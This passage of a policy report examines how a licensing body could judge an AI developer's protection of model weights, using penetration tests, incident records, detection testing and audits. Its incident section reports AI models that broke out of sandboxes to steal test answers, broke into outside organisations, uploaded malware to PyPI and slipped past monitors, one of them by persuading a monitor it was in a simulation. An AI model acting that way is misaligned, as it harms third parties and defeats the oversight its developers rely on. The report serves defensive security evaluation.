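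Stricter definitions and checks on the raw records would make it harder for a weak company to report good metrics. If they cut the share of weak companies with good metrics from 50 to 30 per cent, and good companies did as well as before, good metrics would be 2.7 times as likely at a good company as at a weak one and would raise the probability of SL3 to 64 per cent. Even without these changes, poor metrics would cut the probability of SL3 from 40 to 21 per cent, assuming that 20 per cent of good companies and 50 per cent of weak ones have them.

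## Penetration tests and red-team results

Developer A's attestation and metrics describe its defences but don't show what would happen if somebody tried to get past them. Penetration testers try to do so and report how far they got. A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker against the whole organisation, including its staff, usually without telling the people who defend it.

In the example, the only important finding in Developer A's test summary is that the testers did not reach the weights in six weeks. What the reviewer can conclude from this depends on what the company allowed the testers to do.

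### How the set-up changes the meaning of a pass

Bank regulators have published detailed rules for such tests. The Bank of England has run its CBEST scheme since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar framework, TIBER-EU, and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected banks and other financial firms to undergo such tests.

The scope of a test is the list of systems the testers may attack. If Developer A's scope covered its office network but not the training cluster, even the best testers could not have reached the weights. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator chooses which of a bank's services to test, the bank proposes the systems that support them, and the two agree on the testers' targets, called flags. A licensing body could run the test before training starts by using a dummy file as the flag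 and placing it on the servers that will hold the new weights.

Testers also need a starting point. A team that starts on the public internet with no password mostly tests the outer defences, and if it never gets in, nobody learns how well the inner ones work. Giving the team an engineer's laptop and account also tests the second half of Developer A's claim, that it would probably defeat a disloyal employee. The foreword to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends imitating insiders with high privileges because this tests the controls inside the network.

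Testers who get stuck may ask the company for help, such as access to an internal system, so that they can try the next layer of security. Bank regulators call this a leg-up. It makes good use of a short test, but the report has to mention it, because reaching the weights is much less alarming if the company gave the testers an administrator's account.

Passing a longer test is better evidence of security. Suppose a weak company has one usable route to its weights, and a test team has a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any given week. The team would miss the route 81 per cent of the time in two weeks, 53 per cent in six weeks and 28 per cent in 12. If secure companies always passed, the likelihood ratio of a pass in favour of the company being secure would be 1.2, 1.9 or 3.5 respectively. An equally skilled gang that kept trying for a year would almost certainly find the route. The European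 Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets out DORA's detailed testing rules, requires at least 12 weeks of active testing.

Testers can't use every method a real attacker might. A crime syndicate might threaten an engineer's family, for example, which no tester will do. The EU rules require a test plan that states which techniques the testers may use, including how far they may go in deceiving staff. CBEST allows tests to exclude physical attacks and anything illegal or unethical. A test that excludes physical entry and any approach to staff could provide no evidence about as many as 15 of RAND's 38 attack vectors.

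Developer A chose and paid its testers, and it may have preferred a team that finds little. Banks in CBEST also hire their own testers, but only from companies that the Bank of England has accredited. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of manipulating the result, for instance by leaving weak systems out of the scope, warning its security staff or pressing for a more favorable report. EU banks may sometimes use their own employees as testers, but must hire outside testers for every third test.

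### A verdict, counts or the full findings

One test can give the reviewer three quite different documents. The table's examples are assumed.

| Form of result | Example | What the reviewer learns | Exposure if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The testers did not reach the flag in six weeks | Whether this team succeeded under these rules | Low for a pass |
| Counts by severity, with repair dates | Two critical flaws, five serious, 11 minor; engineers fixed the critical ones in 9 and 21 days | Roughly how much the testers found, and how fast the company repairs | Low after the repairs, medium while a critical flaw is open |
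| Full findings | Each flaw, where it is and how the testers used it | Whether the testers were competent and the repairs deal with the cause | Highest until the repairs, then lower |

A pass or fail verdict doesn't show how close the testers came to succeeding. Two companies could both pass even if the testers never got beyond the first laptop at one and were working on the last control at the other when time ran out. CBEST testers have to explain how far they got in each scenario and what they could have achieved with more time and resources. A licensing body could ask testers for a two-sentence summary of the same information that doesn't name any systems. This would help the reviewer a good deal, with only a little benefit to a thief.

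Flaw counts are less precise than they look. If one company's testers report 18 flaws and another's report three, the first company may have weaker security or better testers. The testers also judge how severe each flaw is, and a client can press them to lower a rating from critical to serious. Repair dates are harder to dispute if the testers returned and confirmed that each repair works, but otherwise they show only that someone marked the flaw as fixed.

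The full findings provide the most assurance, but the reviewer should ask for them only after the flaws are fixed, because disclosing unfixed flaws is dangerous.

### What bank regulators receive

A CBEST project takes nine to twelve months on average, including about 14 weeks for the penetration testing phase. A separate company first researches which attackers the bank should expect and how they work, and the testers build their scenarios on that research. The regulator later receives a report that covers each scenario, the findings and the recommended fixes.

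Before sending the report, the bank has to remove personal details, system names, network addresses and configuration details. The bank and its testers keep this information, but contract clauses allow the regulator to request all the testers' documents and forbid the bank from redacting reports unnecessarily. In the table's terms, the regulator gets something between counts and full findings. Someone who stole the report would learn which kinds of attack had worked, but not the names or addresses of the systems attacked.

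The bank agrees on a repair plan with the regulator rather than receiving a pass or fail, and the regulator then follows the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. Regulators also publish lessons from groups of tests without naming the banks, as in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), so that other banks can benefit.

Under DORA, the authority approves the scope, the research on attackers and the test plan, and hears from the testers at least once a week. After the test it receives one report from the testers and another from the bank's defenders, followed by a summary and a repair plan. It can ask for versions without sensitive information such as machine names, so an authority that doubts its own security can hold less. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* guidance (2025) calls the summary a "sanitised, high-level overview", but the summary still has to include the attack paths, the flaws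 and the root causes of successful attacks, so the authority learns far more than a verdict.

Finally, the authority signs an attestation, which helps authorities in other countries rely on the test instead of ordering their own. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the attestation confirms that the test met the framework's core requirements. It gives the dates, the functions in scope and any that the testers did not get to, whether the bank used its own staff as testers, the length of the active phase, and the documents the authority examined. It does not give the result, and a bank could receive one even if its testers captured every flag.

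For this reason, authorities that rely on each other's tests exchange more than the attestation. If a foreign authority took no part in the test but has an agreement to share the results, the bank also sends it the summary and the repair plan. When a bank operates in several EU countries, the other countries' authorities can ask to observe the test or assign a test manager of their own. They have 20 working days to decide.

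An international licensing body could use a similar arrangement. A national authority would supervise the test of Developer A and send the body an attestation that also states whether the testers reached the flag. The body would hold no findings. European authorities work under a common rulebook, and a centre at the ECB monitors how each country applies the framework, but states that suspect each other of stealing models have nothing comparable. A national authority might also be lenient with its country's leading AI company. Foreign observers would make that harder, but they would also see more of the design.

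Licensing would also change the incentives. The ECB describes its tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments" and intends them to help banks learn. Banks cannot fail these tests, so they have less to lose by hiring good testers and admitting what they found. If a developer needed to pass a test before it could start training, it would have a strong reason to want lenient testers, so a licensing body would need more control over the choice of testers than bank regulators have.

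### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does grade its tests, which it calls force-on-force exercises. A mock attack force tries to get past a power plant's guards and simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor core. At the two sites that process highly enriched uranium, the attackers may also try to steal it. The mock attackers have the abilities listed in the design-basis threat, an official description of the attacker that a site must be able to stop. The design-basis threat has the same role as the attacker class used to define one of RAND's security levels.

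The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* covers 33 exercises at 18 sites in 2025. The agency rated 30 as effective, one as marginal and two as ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards prevent the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but only after the attackers have reached part of it. The public report doesn't name the sites that did badly, and the NRC keeps the details in an unpublished enclosure. A reader who lives near a plant can therefore learn that about 6 per cent of exercises were ineffective, but not whether any of those were at that plant.

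Readers also can't check the NRC's judgement. The agency gave all the findings from the eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 its lowest rating, "very low significance". That may be reasonable, for example if the weakness was easy to correct, but the evidence isn't public.

NRC inspectors see the plant's security design. They walk the site, study the guards' positions and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from members of US special operations forces. Force-on-force testing is therefore a good precedent for publishing only results, but it gives little support to a reviewer who wants to judge security without seeing the design. The inspectors use the design to make the test harder, and RAND similarly recommends giving SL3 testers full access to the design and code.

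A good exercise result also covers only part of a plant's security. Of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections. After 2028, the NRC plans to observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself, instead of running its own. The public totals could look similar even though the plants would have more control over how hard the tests are.

### What testers miss

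Normally nobody knows how many flaws a tester has missed. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, avoided this problem by hiring 30 developers to review the code of a web application whose flaws the researchers already knew. No reviewer found them all, and more experienced reviewers did not necessarily do better. The reviewers worked alone on a small program, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an elite red team would perform. But they could read all the code, which testers attacking from outside usually can't.

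Military tests have had a similar problem on a larger scale. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) looked at how the US Defense Department protected its weapons from hackers. From 2012 to 2017, as 24/7 Wall St. (2018) reported, testers routinely found critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development, using fairly simple tools. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day, according to Federal Times' *Are Pentagon weapons systems vulnerable to cyberattacks?*

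Weapons officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, and they dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Cyber Vulnerabilities in DoD Weapons Systems*. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a developer's confidence in its own defences. GAO also found that the department did not know the full extent of its weapons' flaws, partly because the tests were limited in scope and sophistication. The testers had found the easy flaws, and a more determined team might have found much more.

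In its 2023 SILENTSHIELD exercise, CISA's red team simulated an attack by state hackers on a large federal agency. CISA (2024) reports that the team took complete control of one part of the network but could not reach the rest from there. It entered the rest separately by deceiving an employee, and took control of that too. If the test had ended before the team found this second way in, CISA might have reported that most of the network withstood the attack.

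The agency's defenders never noticed the intruders during this phase. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the team stayed on the network for five months before telling the defenders. The agency's tools did not flag even the eight gigabytes of traffic that the team's faulty program generated in one afternoon. At that rate, a thief could copy Developer A's two terabytes in 250 afternoons. This case shows why a reviewer should ask whether and when the defenders noticed the testers, though one badly defended agency does not show that AI developers are equally careless.

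The team also moved from the agency's network into a partner organisation's network. CISA notes that regular assessments and audits rarely test such paths, partly because the networks have different owners and the legal agreements are complicated. Developer A has the same kind of connections to its cloud provider and contractors, and a test that only Developer A authorised will normally stop at the edge of its own network.

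### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A reviewer can roughly estimate how many flaws testers missed by having two teams examine the same system separately and comparing their findings. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws in Developer A's systems, the second finds 10, and six flaws are on both lists (assumed figures). The second team found six of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of the flaws that exist. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, there are 20. In general,

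estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws that both found

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain that neither found.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there are 30 flaws, 15 easy and 15 hard, and each team finds 70 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Each team would find 12 on average, with seven or eight in common, and the formula would give a total of about 19. The reviewer would think that about three flaws were still unfound, when the true number was 13 or 14. If the teams specialise in different things, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

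The estimate is unreliable with such small numbers, even when the assumptions hold. If the teams had found five flaws in common instead of six, the estimate of remaining flaws would be seven. If they had found seven in common, it would be two. The reviewer should treat the result as a warning that flaws remain, not as a count of them.

The method reveals little, because the reviewer needs only the three numbers. But someone other than the developer should compare the two lists, because the developer could count two different flaws as the same one, which would increase the overlap and make its systems look more thoroughly searched than they are.

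### Attackers stronger than the testers

A test can show that the weights are vulnerable to attackers more skilled than the testers, but not that they are safe from them. If testers with a criminal gang's skills reach the weights, an intelligence agency could too, but the agency might also succeed where those testers fail.

A team of six testers working for six weeks puts in 36 person-weeks. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard has the equivalent of 1,000 people, who put in 52,000 person-weeks in a year, over 1,400 times as much. Ordinary testers would also lack that attacker's expertise, however much time they had.

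Giving testers a leg-up can make up some of the difference between their abilities and a state's. If a state would probably obtain an administrator's account eventually, Developer A can give the testers one and see whether the remaining layers of security stop them. This shows more about how well the security would withstand a state than a test from outside does, but the testers may still attack the remaining layers less skilfully than a state would.

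### How AI changes the life of a result

By 2026, AI systems could find previously unknown software flaws in bulk, and Sperisen and colleagues found that AI has given novices hacking abilities. As a result, a system that resisted good testers in January may contain flaws that a much less skilled attacker can find in June, so test results go out of date sooner.

Suppose, for illustration, that criminals have a 3 per cent chance each month of finding a new way to Developer A's weights. A year after a clean test, there is still a 69 per cent chance that they have found none. If AI raises the monthly rate to 15 per cent, that chance drops below 70 per cent in the third month and to 14 per cent after a year. TIBER-EU tests normally take place every three years, which would be far too seldom for a licence at the higher rate. An expiry date on each result would help, as would a new test whenever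 a much more capable hacking model comes out.

The same AI systems could make testing cheaper. A developer could have them search its software for flaws every week instead of paying a human team to do it once a year. Frontier developers may even have an advantage over criminals, since they can use their strongest models before releasing them. How much this helps depends on how quickly the flaws can be repaired. If the AI finds 400 flaws in a week and the engineers can fix 50, the developer is left with a list of 350 unfixed flaws, which needs as much protection as the weights.

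Cheap tests also create problems for the reviewer. A developer that can run 100 of them can pick the best from more results. Two teams that use the same AI model will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws based on their lists will be too low. An AI system that searches code does not test whether a guard would let a stranger into the building or whether an engineer would accept a bribe.

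### What Developer A's test is worth

Developer A set the scope of its six-week test and hired the testers. Suppose that 90 per cent of companies that meet SL3, and 60 per cent of those that don't, would pass a test they had arranged themselves. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the reviewer's probability that Developer A meets SL3 from 40 to 50 per cent.

The reviewer could instead require a new six-week test with its own scope. A flag would be placed on the servers that hold weights. One team would start outside the network and another with an engineer's account, and the testers would come from an approved list. If 80 per cent of companies that meet SL3 and 25 per cent of those that don't would pass (these figures are also assumed), the ratio is 3.2 and a pass raises the probability that the company meets SL3 to 68 per cent. The reviewer could still receive the result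 as a single line, so this better evidence would reveal almost nothing more about the company's security to the licensing body. The testers would learn a good deal about the network, whoever chose them.

Even among good companies, one in five would fail the harder test. A failure would cut the probability of SL3 to 15 per cent, so a developer that fails should be allowed to repair the flaws and take the test again. The reviewer would need to count the attempts, because a weak company that keeps trying will eventually pass when a red team misses its flaws.

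Even a pass on the harder test isn't enough for approval, which requires a ratio of 13.5. If the pass were independent of the SOC 3 report and the metrics, the three together would have a ratio of about 6.5.

Suppose that 95 per cent of companies that could stop a leading state would pass the reviewer's test, and that 85 per cent of companies that could not would also pass. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.12 and raise the probability that Developer A would stop a leading state from 10 to 11 per cent. Those pass rates suit a group of applicants that mostly meet SL3 already. With the weaker mix of companies assumed earlier, the ratio would be about 1.8 and the probability would rise to 17 per cent, but only because a pass would help to rule out companies that could not stop criminals either.

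## Incident histories and the problem of undetected theft

Penetration testers work for a few weeks, but real thieves may have had years to try. The last of Developer A's four documents is its incident record, which in this hypothetical example lists no known theft in the three years since the company first trained a model worth stealing.

### Three explanations for a clean record

The company's security may be good. But it may also have had few attackers, or it may not have noticed the ones who succeeded.

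Suppose gangs that try to steal Developer A's weights succeed half the time, but have tried only once every ten years on average because the company's older models weren't very valuable. The company would then have had an 86 per cent chance of getting through three years without a theft. If the new model attracts one attempt a year, the company should expect to lose its weights about every two years, even with the same defences and the same clean record. The licence is for the new model, so a clean record from years when the old models attracted few attempts is weak evidence that the new model's weights are secure.

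Theft of model weights is harder to notice than theft of most valuable things, because a thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place, and the model goes on answering customers as before. Servers read those files every time they start up, so one more reading doesn't stand out. Anthropic found out about its unmonitored AI agent because the agent had deleted jobs, but copying a file does no such damage. The thief may leave indirect traces, such as an odd log entry or a rise in outgoing data, but a skilled thief will try to avoid or erase them.

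After a theft, discovery depends largely on what the thief does with the copy. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND counted became known because people posted the weights online. An extortionist would also reveal the theft. An intelligence agency would more likely run the model quietly on its own computers, so the thefts that SL4 and SL5 are meant to prevent are the ones developers are least likely to discover.

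### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut, called the rule of three, for estimating the risk of something that hasn't happened yet. If thefts occur independently at an average rate of r per developer per year, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is e^(−rn). A developer-year is one developer observed for one year. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5 per cent of the time. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so

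upper bound on the yearly rate ≈ 3 / n

Ten developers observed for three years make 30 developer-years. If none of them lost its weights, the rate is probably below 10 per cent a year. But this assumes that every theft comes to light. If only a share d of them do, the bound becomes

3 / (d × n)

If half of thefts are detected, the figure rises to 20 per cent a year. If one in ten is detected, it rises to 100 per cent, an average of one theft per developer per year.

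For a single developer over three years, the bound is one theft a year even with perfect detection, which is too high to be useful to a reviewer. Developer A claims that thieves at SL3 have less than a 5 per cent chance of getting the weights over two years, or about 2.5 per cent a year. By the same rule, a reviewer would need 120 developer-years of clean records to support that claim from those records alone with perfect detection, or 240 if half of thefts are detected. Ten developers would take 12 or 24 years to supply them, and by then both the models and the thieves would be different. Pooling also treats the developers as alike, so a low average could hide one very insecure company.

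There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of somebody breaking into a frontier developer and taking its weights. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists the known security lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic up to mid-2026, and none is a theft of weights. The Meta and Mistral leaks were different because both companies had already given copies to outsiders. If a reviewer counted one of them, the bound would be about 4.7 / n, or 16 per cent a year for 30 developer-years.

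### From the record to a likelihood ratio

Three years are too few for a useful bound, but the reviewer can still apply the odds rule. Assume the yearly chance of a theft is 2 per cent if Developer A's claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. How strongly a clean record supports the claim then depends on what share of thefts the company would notice.

| Share of thefts noticed | No known theft in three years, claim true | No known theft in three years, claim false | Ratio | Probability of SL3, starting from 40% |
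|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94% | 51% | 1.84 | 55% |
| Half | 97% | 73% | 1.33 | 47% |
| One in ten | 99% | 94% | 1.06 | 41% |

The assumed chance of detecting a theft is one in two for criminals and disloyal employees, and one in ten for a leading state. Developer A's record gives a likelihood ratio of 1.06, which raises the probability that it would stop such a state from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Even with perfect detection, the company would need about 13 years without a detected theft to reach the combined ratio of 13.5 required for approval.

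The table also assumes that secure and insecure companies are equally good at noticing thefts, which is unlikely. If a company that meets SL3 would notice 80 per cent of thefts and a weak one only 10 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.01. If the weak company would notice none, the ratio is 0.95, and a clean record counts slightly against the developer. The reviewer therefore needs to know how good Developer A is at noticing thefts before drawing any conclusion from its record.

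### What developers have failed to notice

Several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, none of them a theft of weights, give some idea of how well frontier developers notice security breaches.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries the *New York Times* report, cites two unnamed people who said the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), they didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. The story came out in July 2024, so anyone relying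 on public reports would have missed the incident for more than a year.

In April 2026, unauthorized users got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered to only a limited number of companies because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

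Anthropic's August risk report describes what is probably the same episode. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They could use the model but did not get its weights. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview was available this way for about two weeks, until Anthropic received an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The two weeks are a better guide than the 90 minutes to how fast Anthropic notices a problem, because the 90 minutes began only after the tip, and without it the access would have lasted longer.

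In the next cases, the intruders were AI models. Developers test their models' hacking ability with exercises in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have no route to the internet. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. They had broken out of a sandbox to steal the answers to a test, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that they were loose for several days before the company realised. Casar (2026), a US congressman, points out in a letter to Anthropic that an OpenAI team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May, but that nobody escalated it.

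OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. An outside partner's test environment had an open internet connection that neither company knew about. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything either. In one incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of software packages. PyPI's automatic defences removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only from the July review.

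Even that review missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had overlooked. These runs included the break-in, which Anthropic announced on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

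Anthropic had transcripts of these attacks on file throughout. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the incidents happened in a category of traffic with a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent, so a single suspicious request had a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a monitor. An attack made up of hundreds of requests was more likely to reach one, but the monitor might have seen only a fragment of it.

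The last case is the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that caused the gap also switched off the log, so the count of flagged conversations for those eleven months would have been zero whether or not any contractor had misused the model. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, and an AI model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse, but Anthropic still concluded that the gap meant "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

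| Incident | How long before the developer noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors using Mythos Preview | About two weeks | A tip from outside |
| OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face | Several days | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it |
| The first three break-ins by Claude models | Up to about three months | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| The fourth break-in by a Claude model | About seven months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |

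None of these intrusions seems to have first come to light through an alarm that the developer's own staff acted on. The list is biased, though, because an intrusion that an alarm stops within ten minutes rarely becomes news. The test environments were also separate from the systems that hold weights. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening those systems by cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It may therefore be much better at noticing a theft of weights than these delays suggest. But assuming that a company would notice half of all thefts doesn't look pessimistic when it has left evidence of break-ins unread for months.

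### Whether many incidents are a bad sign

Anthropic accounts for most of these incidents, and people disagree about whether that counts against it. attacksurfaceai argues that the company's lapses in spring 2026 show that its baseline security is low. Besides the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, there were two accidents in March. Anthropic left thousands of internal files, including a draft announcement of the model, on a publicly accessible system, and days later it released about 1,900 files of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither accident required a skilled attacker. A company that makes simple mistakes in several places within a few weeks has probably made some around its weights too.

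A developer that reports no incidents may have found none because nobody looked. The Next Web noted in August that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about failures of their own safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found the company's August report moderately reassuring. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would disclose them all.

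The summer's disclosures support this view. *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026) says that by 6 August Meta had also reported that one of its models had got into another company's systems. Three developers had now disclosed such cases in just over two weeks. At least in Anthropic's case, the number of known incidents jumped because somebody searched old files, not because its models had started misbehaving.

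Raw counts of reported incidents can rank two companies in the wrong order. Suppose one company has ten incidents in a year, notices eight and reports all eight, while another has 40, notices four and reports two. A reviewer who compared only the reports would prefer the second company, even though it had four times as many incidents.

Reporting many incidents is evidence of candour, but a candid company can still be bad at detecting incidents. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by its models. thezvi replies that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have caught them. Anthropic's disclosures are therefore good evidence that its reports are true, but much weaker evidence that it has found everything. A more watchful company would report many small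 incidents that its own staff had caught within hours.

A company can also keep an event off its incident record through its choice of words. The Spokesman-Review quotes Anthropic describing the source code release as "human error, not a security breach". That may be a fair description, but a licensing body should write its own definition of an incident so that developers can't decide case by case what counts as one.

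The body should also avoid counting incidents against a developer, since that would give developers a reason to stop looking for them. It could punish concealment and late reporting instead. Even a strict reporting deadline, like the 72 hours in the SAFE-AI model, does not help with an incident that nobody has noticed.

### Near misses and planted thefts

Near misses are more useful to a reviewer than thefts because there are more of them. Suppose that intruders got past Developer A's outer layer of defence four times in three years, and that the inner layer stopped them each time. Suppose also that tests show the inner layer stops nine intruders in ten. The company should then expect 0.4 thefts every three years, or a chance of about 13 per cent each year. That is closer to the 20 per cent assumed for an insecure company than to the 2 per cent assumed for a secure one, even though the record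 contains no theft.

The record should also show when each incident began, who noticed it and when. If thefts typically take seven months to detect, the most recent seven months of a clean record provide almost no evidence that nothing was stolen, and Developer A's three clean years should count as about two and a half.

Reports from outsiders give a rough estimate of how many incidents a developer misses. If outsiders told Developer A about five incidents and its staff already knew of three, the staff seem to notice about 60 per cent of incidents. Five is a small sample, and the true figure may well be lower because outsiders tend to see the more obvious incidents.

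The best way to find out whether a company would notice a theft is to stage several. A tester puts a dummy file the size of the real weights on the servers that hold them, then tries to copy it out on dates the defenders don't know, using a different method and speed each time. The company gives the tester access from the start, because the test measures only whether anyone notices. An alarm counts only if a person acts on it, since a filter meant to remove false alarms can also remove real ones. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, by thezvi's reading, a second filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also threw out most of the real cases for two kinds of misbehaviour.

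The rule of three also applies to these tests. If the defenders catch all 30 staged thefts, the share they miss is probably below 10 per cent. A company could run 30 such tests in a year, but it would need three decades to accumulate 30 developer-years of real history. If the defenders caught 16 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 80 per cent, and the reviewer could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was at least about 60 per cent.

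Developers already do some related testing. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic also replayed break-ins by its own models to see whether newer monitors would have caught them. Its live monitors caught them reliably, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI attack, which had worried Anthropic most. That monitor accepted the model's false conclusion that it was in a simulation. A human thief could similarly try to disguise the copying of weights as a routine backup. Replays take little effort, but they test monitors only against attacks the company already knows about, so they can't replace new staged thefts.

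A staged theft can only show whether defenders would detect thieves about as skilled as the testers. CISA's SILENTSHIELD team went unnoticed for months, and a state operation might be even harder to detect. The one-in-ten figure for states would therefore remain a guess even if Developer A's defenders caught every tester.

If the company caught 80 per cent of staged thefts, and would catch the same share of real ones, the likelihood ratio for the three clean years would rise from 1.33 to 1.61, and the probability of SL3 from 47 to 52 per cent. The detection rate itself would probably be stronger evidence than this increase reflects, since few companies with weak security could achieve it.

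### How much of the record to hand over

An incident record is fairly safe to share if it leaves out how the intruders got in and how they were detected. The reviewer mainly needs the dates, who noticed the intrusion, how many layers of defence were left, and whether the company has fixed the cause. Broad ranges such as "within a day" or "within a month" are precise enough for the reviewer and less useful to a thief trying to work out how long he has.

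Even details that look harmless can help an attacker. In the Mythos Preview case, according to Fortune, the group guessed where to find the model partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. A reviewer should therefore have a reason for every detail it requests, including details about incidents that ended years ago.

How carefully the reviewer should protect the detection rate from staged thefts depends on the result. A rate of 80 per cent might deter a gang, but the reviewer should protect a rate of 10 per cent as carefully as a "fail", because it would encourage thieves. The testers and the developer should keep the list of unnoticed staged thefts to themselves until the developer has closed the gaps, because that list is as dangerous as any other list of unfixed flaws.

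Anthropic similarly describes the known weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents only in the unredacted version of its August report, to keep them out of search engines and AI training data.

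## Conclusions from someone or something that has seen the design

None of the four documents in Developer A's file shows how its defences work. The reviewer could learn more from a trusted intermediary, a person or body that examines the design and passes on only a conclusion. A SOC 2 auditor does part of this job, but mainly checks that controls operate as described. An intermediary would have to judge whether those controls would stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal engineer.

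### An auditor in the developer's secure room

In the simplest arrangement, an auditor with a security clearance goes to Developer A's building and reads the network diagrams, configurations and code in a locked room. The auditor questions the engineers, keeps no copies, and sends the reviewer a verdict with reasons.

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed such rooms for AI audits, citing the leaks from Meta and Mistral. Intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry already use them. Visitors hand over their phones at the door, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search for devices left behind. A less strict alternative is a stripped-down laptop that does little except connect to the developer's systems. It has no USB port or printer connection, so its user can read and type but can't easily take large files away.

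Volkov and colleagues mainly wanted to protect weights. A secure room protects weights better than it protects security designs, because nobody can memorise two terabytes of weights, but an auditor can easily remember an alarm threshold or the names of the employees who approve copies. Developer A could change the threshold and the approvers after the auditor leaves, but it can protect the layout of its data centre only by letting few people see it and vetting them well. Hurel and colleagues suggest further precautions, such as logging each session, making access expire automatically, and checking the evaluator's own security before the work starts. In May 2026 they knew of no shared international standard for this kind of access.

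The reviewer also needs to know how the auditor reached the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a report that gives the scope, anything left out and why, the conclusions, the reasoning, and the repairs needed. It recommends sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The company can publish a summary, which the auditor signs to confirm that it is fair. A licensing body that worried about the security of its own archive could accept the summary alone.

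An invented summary for Developer A might say that the auditor examined all 30 routes that matter at SL3 and found that 28 are well defended and two depend on a single control. The reviewer could then require a second control on those two routes as a condition of the licence. A thief who stole the summary would learn that two routes are weaker than the rest, but not which two. The auditor's notes could stay in a sealed safe in the secure room, so that another auditor could check the reasoning later. If the reviewer kept a cryptographic fingerprint of the notes, the developer couldn't replace them without being caught.

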